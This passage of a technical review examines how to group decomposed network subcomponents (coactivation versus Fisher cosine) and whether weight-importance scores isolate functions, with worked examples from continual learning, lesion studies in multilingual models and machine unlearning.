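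### Ten ways to group subcomponents

A more direct test of fine sorting starts with pieces of a network whose correct groups are known. Parameter decomposition provides these pieces in toy networks, but researchers still have to group the subcomponents into mechanisms, and Braun and colleagues said they hadn't tuned that step carefully.

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report by Mayner on the website of Goodfire, the company behind VPD, compares ten measures of similarity between subcomponents. Mayner tested them on 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. The favorite, named in advance, was Fisher cosine, which compares the effects of two subcomponents on the network's output. The main rival was coactivation, which counts subcomponents as similar when they have high causal importance on the same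 inputs.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together, and corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (maximum shared pairs − expected shared pairs)

For example, suppose the true groups of six items are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a method produces {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The true grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together, the method's grouping puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. By chance, the expected overlap would be 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs. The ARI takes the maximum overlap to be the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, so the score is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

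Mayner told each method the correct number of groups. The AUC here is the chance that a pair from the same mechanism looks more similar than a pair from different mechanisms:

| Similarity measure | ARI | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, with importance above 0.01 counted as "on" | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Randomly shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
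| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |

Coactivation was almost perfect, and Fisher cosine was no better than the shuffled control. Coactivation still beat Fisher cosine in 99.6% of the comparisons that varied the number of groups.

K-FAC can have an AUC of 0.94 and still score poorly on clustering when groups are small. With 100 mechanisms of two subcomponents each, every subcomponent has one correct partner and 198 wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of the wrong partners, or a dozen, will look more similar than the correct one. K-FAC's similarities therefore contained information about the mechanisms that the clustering step partly lost. K-FAC's clustering score also differed greatly between decomposition methods. It averaged 0.80 on the five VPD networks, so the overall average implies only about 0.06 on the 15 SPD networks. However, the VPD result covers only input matrices, because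 the output matrices failed a quality check.

### Same effect, different trigger

Fisher cosine compares mechanisms only by their effects on the output, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that have the same effect. For example, one mechanism might close quotations in novels and another might close strings in computer code. Both raise the probability of a quotation mark, but coactivation separates them easily because they are rarely needed at the same time.

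K-FAC can separate them too. Its measure of the overlap between two pieces of a matrix, uvᵀ and u′v′ᵀ, is

(uᵀGu′) · (vᵀAv′)

The first factor compares how the pieces affect the output. The second equals E[(v·a)(v′·a)], the average product of their activations, which is a kind of coactivation. If the two pieces never respond to the same input, the second factor is zero, and so is the overlap. This probably explains much of K-FAC's lead over Fisher cosine.

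Mayner confirmed the blind spot in artificial cases. When mechanisms had identical effects and independent triggers, coactivation's ARI was 0.484 higher than Fisher cosine's. When the triggers were correlated at 0.5, the difference fell to 0.221. Across all the artificial cases, including those with different effects, Fisher cosine's ARI was 0.161 higher, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which measure was better.

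However, the blind spot doesn't fully explain why Fisher cosine fails on the 20 published decompositions. Those toy networks learn to compute x + ReLU(x) for each input x at that input's own output, so different mechanisms should affect different outputs. An AUC below 0.5 on these networks suggests another problem, perhaps in how the measure treats subcomponents that act through shared neurons.

On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, the order reversed. Fisher cosine had an ARI of 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while coactivation was at chance. Mayner doesn't count this as a win for Fisher cosine, because coactivation's AUC was only 0.47, so the causal importance values carried no usable information about the groups. Still, the result shows that effects on the output can help identify groups when information about triggers is missing or unreliable.

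### An advantage built into the test

Coactivation's near-perfect score on the toy networks is less impressive than it looks, because the causal importance values it uses come from the same decomposition that it is grouping. If that decomposition has succeeded, it has already done most of the sorting. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes the groups in such toy models as straightforward to identify. Subcomponents that process the same input feature in different layers switch on together, and those for different features switch on independently.

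On real text, two mechanisms can be active together even if neither depends on the other. For example, indentation and closing brackets are both common in computer code, so the mechanisms for them will often be active at the same time. This would tend to merge them, while their different effects on the output would help keep them apart.

Mayner also compared the measures on the language model with 67 million parameters that Braun and colleagues had decomposed. Mayner had planned to choose settings on some documents and test them on others, but the dataset didn't record which document each passage came from. Before seeing any test results, Mayner fixed a new plan that used separate sequences instead. Mayner sorted the subcomponents into 1,024 groups, and the main test measured how much the model's predictions changed when only some groups were kept. Coactivation did best, while K-FAC and Fisher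 cosine both did worse than a control that ignored the direction of each subcomponent's effect.

The differences were large on individual behaviors. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, and those groups alone restored 99.9% of the lost prediction. Removing the groups selected by K-FAC lowered it by 1.8 nats, and those groups alone restored 0.1%.

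Such large drops could also mean that coactivation's groups contain parts that the model needs for almost any text. On a prompt that needed a closing parenthesis, removing the groups lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 18.3 nats. Going from certainty to a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would lower it by only 10.8, so the removal must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. Mayner also found that removing coactivation's groups changed unrelated predictions more than removing K-FAC's did. Coactivation is clearly better at collecting the parts that a behavior needs, but these results don't show that it leaves out parts that belong to something else.

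### A fair test for single weights

The failure of Fisher cosine in Mayner's work doesn't settle whether importance scores can sort weights. Fisher cosine compares the output effects of two subcomponents, whereas a diagonal Fisher score is computed for a single weight.

Fisher scores are usually averaged over inputs, which makes them convenient for pruning but discards information about which directions matter on the same inputs. For a direction uvᵀ, the Fisher score on one input is roughly (u·g)²(v·a)², which is large only when the direction is active and its effect matters. Two directions whose scores rise and fall together across inputs are therefore coactive in much the same sense as subcomponents with matching causal importance. Single weights can be compared in the same way, without a decomposition.

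A decisive test would need a network with known mechanisms that share weights. The hand-built design that packs many small networks into a large one would work, because every weight is a known sum of contributions. The test should include mechanisms that have the same effect but different triggers, mechanisms that have different effects but are usually active together, and mechanisms that are rarely needed. Researchers could then compare single weights, K-FAC directions and the true components on the same inputs, measuring coactivation with ablations rather than with values learned by a decomposition.

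The test would also need a different measure of success, because the ARI assumes that each item belongs to one group. A shared weight belongs to several, so even a perfect method would have to give a wrong answer for it. A better measure would compare each weight's estimated contribution to every mechanism with its known contribution. Importance scores would pass the test if per-input scores for single weights recovered those contributions about as well as the directions did. They can't recover them in the two-weight network, because its weights score the same on every input.

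## Does acting on high-scoring weights change one function only?

If the highest-scoring weights for a skill implement that skill, holding them in place should preserve it while the network learns something else, and deleting them should remove it without affecting other skills. Directions found with L3D, NPEFF and VPD have passed small versions of this test, but removing low-curvature directions to erase memorized text also damaged arithmetic. For scores of single weights, most of the evidence comes from continual learning, which aims to preserve old skills while a network learns new ones, and from unlearning, which aims to remove a chosen skill.

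### How well a penalty protects old skills

EWC penalizes moving a weight away from its old value, and the penalty grows with the weight's Fisher score. Li and colleagues tested it mainly in cases where the network is given the task's identity, because earlier work had shown that EWC does poorly without that information.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, tested the harder setting. Their image classifier learned 50 classes and then another 50 in batches, without seeing old images again, and finally had to choose among all 100. A network that remembered only the last batch could score at most 10% with batches of ten classes and 5% with batches of five. Their results for four methods were:

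| Method | Batches of ten | Batches of five |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| EWC with reversed logits | 66.2% | 58.9% |

EWC and Synaptic Intelligence thus did about as well as a network with no memory of earlier batches. Liu and Chang attribute this to the empirical Fisher, which is close to zero on confidently classified examples because it depends on the squared gap between the predicted probability and the right answer.

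Their remedy is to flip the sign of every logit while computing the scores. Suppose the logits are 5 for the right class and 0 for two wrong ones. The right class then has a probability of 0.987, and the squared gap between that probability and 1 is 0.0002. With the signs flipped, the probability is 0.003 and the squared gap is 0.99, so the weights leading to the right output score highly. However, the scores are no longer Fisher information, because they measure the sensitivity of predictions that the network doesn't make.

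*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) corrects the same fault by dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. In a small network trained on data with 5% wrong labels, mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total score before the correction and 5% after it. An uncorrected score can therefore mostly measure which weights affect the examples that the network gets wrong.

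The benefit of the correction varied by task. On a segmentation task, which requires outlining objects in photographs, the average overlap with the true outlines was 9.2% without a penalty, 9.5% with EWC and 46.8% with the correction. On ImageNet-R, an image classification benchmark, the corresponding accuracies were 29.0%, 59.8% and 63.3%, and the gain over EWC was 2.0 points in a separate test on held-out data. The same kind of test showed no clear difference on language tasks. Logit reversal reached only 56.9% on ImageNet-R, less than plain EWC, so the large gains that Liu and Chang found don't occur in every setting.

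These differences make EWC's failures hard to interpret, because a network may forget due to badly estimated scores even if scoring single weights is a sound idea.

### What a penalty on a shared weight protects

Some problems remain even with perfect scores. In the two-weight network with weights 3 and 1, suppose the old task uses only feature A, (1, 1), which gives an output of 4. A new task requires the output for feature B, (1, −1), to rise from 2 to 6. Adding (2, −2) to the weights does this and leaves the output for A at 4.

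Both weights have a Fisher score of 1 on the old task. With λ = 1, EWC's penalty for this harmless change is ½(2² + 2²) = 4. If the new loss is half the squared error, training stops when the output for B reaches 4.67 with λ = 1, or 2.67 with λ = 10. The larger penalty blocks most of the new learning without any benefit to A, because the change would not have harmed A.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. With λ = 1, it is 1 both for a change of (1, 1), which raises the output for A by 2, and for a change of (1, −1), which doesn't affect A. The full Fisher matrix would give penalties of 2 and 0.

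A weight that serves two circuits gets a score that sums its importance to each. The single weight m from the earlier example had a score of 0.10, of which 0.09 came from a common feature and 0.01 from a rare one. Sharing m gives the rare circuit ten times the protection it would have with its own weight. But if a later task requires changing only the rare circuit, almost all of the penalty for changing m comes from the common one. Wiest acknowledges that one averaged score per weight can hide sensitivity that exists only on some inputs or is spread over overlapping pathways, a related limit of all such penalties.

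Poor scores can also hinder learning. Liu and Chang found that Memory Aware Synapses gives high scores to weights behind large negative logits, which hardly affect the predicted probabilities. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies continual learning to networks for physical simulation, warns that large Fisher scores or a large λ can make later tasks slower or harder to learn.

### Which features a new task overwrites

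Superposition should make forgetting worse, since training on one feature can disturb others that share its dimensions. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out when this happens in a toy model. Each feature i has an activity fᵢ and a vector φᵢ, and the network's output is w · Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ, where w is a vector that reads the features out. During a training step on a new task, φᵢ moves on average by

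η(βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ E[fᵢfⱼ]) w

Here η is the learning rate, and βᵢ is the average product of the right answer and fᵢ, which measures how useful feature i is for the new task. The readout's response to feature j is γⱼ = w · φⱼ.

If a feature is never active in the new task, both terms are zero and its vector doesn't move, even if it overlaps with others. A feature is at greater risk if it is active but useless for the new task, so that βᵢ is zero. If it is active alone and the readout responds to it, training pushes φᵢ away from w until the response disappears, although the old task may still need the feature.

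Masip and colleagues confirmed this pattern on five tasks learned in sequence. Forgetting was greatest when every feature was active in every task but each task used only its own features. Adding readouts increased forgetting because it left fewer directions that no readout responded to.

Tasks that shared no features began to interfere with each other when the network had more layers. Weight superposition probably explains part of this. In the one-layer version, each feature has its own column of weights. With a second layer, all features pass through the same matrix, so training on one can change how the network represents the others.

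In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied which features forgetting affects most. They turned 50 known features into signals of 2,000 numbers and trained a network to compress each signal into nine numbers (five in another version), then sort it into one of 25 classes. Each task used different features, and training mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks.

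The study measured the length of each feature's vector and how much other features overlapped with it. Short, heavily overlapped vectors shrank fastest. Long vectors shrank little even when their overlap was high, and features generally became more stable over time. Overlap fell briefly at the start of each task and then rose again. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how much this shrinkage hurt performance.

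Masip and colleagues also followed features in a vision transformer that learned five two-class tasks. They matched features between stages of training using crosscoders, which learn one shared list of features for several versions of a model. Old features mostly faded and did not overlap much more than before. Rebuilding the old classifiers to match the features' new directions restored accuracy only on the first task, so reading the features in the wrong direction cannot alone explain most of the loss.

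Wasilewski and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting requires preserving features and their readouts across layers, and limiting how far parameters move is not enough. They chose stored examples over stronger penalties to keep the experiment simple. Repeating the experiment with EWC would show whether Fisher scores protect the weak, overlapping features that are most at risk.

### Lesions in multilingual models

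Deleting weights is a more direct test than protecting them. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, deleted high-scoring weights from six language models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French novels and scored every weight θ for each language by

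|θ| · Σₜ |∂L/∂θ|

where L is the loss in that language and the sum runs over the steps of fine-tuning. The 1% of weights with the highest total over the three languages formed a shared core.

To find weights specific to one language, the researchers took each weight's percentile in that language and subtracted the higher of its percentiles in the other two languages. A weight at 0.90 for French, 0.60 for English and 0.50 for Chinese gets a French score of 0.30, while a weight at 0.99 in all three gets zero. They again selected the top 1% of weights.

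Cui and colleagues then set each group of weights to zero and tested how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Zeroing the shared core lowered the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60.3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far above the roughly 150,000 that would result from guessing uniformly among all the model's tokens.

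A model this badly damaged would fail at almost anything, so the core lesion reveals little about what the deleted weights do. Cui and colleagues compared it with random deletions, so the number of deleted weights alone probably doesn't explain the damage. But their score multiplies by weight size, so the core probably contains many unusually large weights, unlike a random set. They acknowledge that they still need to test lesions of different sizes and compare lesions that harm general ability equally.

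The language-specific lesions are more informative because the models still worked. In Mistral-8B, each lesion harmed predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also affected each other's speakers more than they affected Chinese speakers. This pattern is evidence of selectivity, whereas finding "French weights" alone is not, because any ranking has a top 1%. Measuring the loss in all three languages after each lesion would test selectivity more directly than brain scans do.

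### Forgetting chosen data

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) does this with Fisher scores. The method shrinks only the weights that score much higher on the unwanted data than on the full data, in proportion to the difference. Deleting every weight that scores highly on the unwanted data would also remove weights that are important for the rest of the data.

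With the settings in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a weight changes only if its score on the unwanted record is more than ten times its overall score. A weight that scores 0.5 on the record and 0.01 overall is multiplied by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A weight that scores 0.5 on the record and 0.1 overall stays the same, because the ratio is only five.

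According to *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024), badly chosen settings lead either to no forgetting or to a drastic drop in performance. Weights shared between features can cause either outcome. In the two-weight network, both weights score 1 on feature B and 1 overall, so neither is selected for dampening and the network still responds to B.

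The network with a single weight m = 2 shows the opposite failure. Suppose the common feature now appears on 4.5% of inputs and the rare one on 0.5%. To forget the rare feature, the method compares m's score of 1 on that feature's inputs with its overall score of 0.05. The ratio is 20, so m shrinks to 0.1, which nearly erases the response to both features. The weight looks specific to the rare feature only because the overall average includes many inputs where neither feature appears. Cui and colleagues' percentile comparison guards against this mistake because it subtracts the strongest competing use rather than an average.

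According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), the method uses the empirical Fisher, so it could also miss the data that a model has memorized most strongly.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested more generally whether sharing causes side effects. They trained six language models on Wikipedia, separating knowledge of biology from other knowledge to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. When loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the least separated model had worsened on other topics about four times as much as the best-separated models under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The third result is weak because the error ranges overlap. The training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models,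 but all were compared using the same data and unlearning methods.

### When the right weights are known

Researchers usually can't check whether unlearning changed the right weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store which facts. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

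They then applied three existing unlearning methods and measured the chance that a weight from the right set showed more sign of editing than one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. The best of the three scored 0.515, although it removed the facts from the model's answers almost as well as a method that was given the right set. That method scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could edit only those weights.

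To test whether the facts were gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the edited models on details of other people, then asked for the forgotten details 200 times. The new data didn't contain those details, so any that came back must have survived the unlearning. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well, so editing the right weights is not always necessary for lasting removal.

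None of the three methods used Fisher scores, but these models would be good for testing them. The known weights are where training stored a fact. They are only part of the circuit that recalls it, since other weights still have to process the question, but a useful score should identify them far more often than chance.

### What selective damage proves

Selective damage shows that a set of weights matters more to one task than to another. In the absolute-value network, deleting the weight into the first neuron harms only positive inputs, even though that weight is only half of the path those inputs take.

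The set may also be too large. Adding a weight that has no effect wouldn't change the result, and 1% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights, any number of which could be irrelevant. Deleting smaller parts of the set would help to find the irrelevant ones, though a useful weight can look unnecessary if other weights compensate for its deletion.

Deleting the whole set of weights at once also can't show whether they work together. In the same network, deleting both weights on one path does no more damage than deleting either alone, while deleting one weight from each path does twice as much. Comparing the damage from deleting weights together with the damage from deleting them separately can therefore reveal which ones depend on each other.

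A convincing lesion test needs controls for several other explanations:

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Random sets with the same number of weights in each layer | Any deletion of this size does the damage |
| Random sets matched for weight size | Deleting large weights does the damage |
| Several tasks, each with its own set | One task is more fragile than the others |
| Lesions of several sizes, compared at equal general damage | The skill fails because the whole model fails |
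| Brief retraining | The skill is still stored but temporarily inaccessible |

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) applies the first control, using random sets with as many parameters as the sets chosen by localization methods. It also includes a version that edits every component.

It is easy to overlook that one function may be more fragile than another. Suppose that deleting a random 1% of a model's weights lowers its French score by 30 points and its English score by 5. If deleting the supposed French weights produced the same gap, that would not show that those weights are specific to French. Researchers also need to find a set of English weights whose deletion harms English more than French. Testing three languages with three lesions was therefore a strength of Cui and colleagues' design.

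When the retraining data covers the lost skill, a model may relearn the skill quickly from related knowledge that the lesion was never meant to remove. The lesioned model should therefore be compared with a model that never learned the skill and gets the same retraining. Wybitul and colleagues used a similar reference, a model trained without the biology articles, to decide when to stop unlearning.
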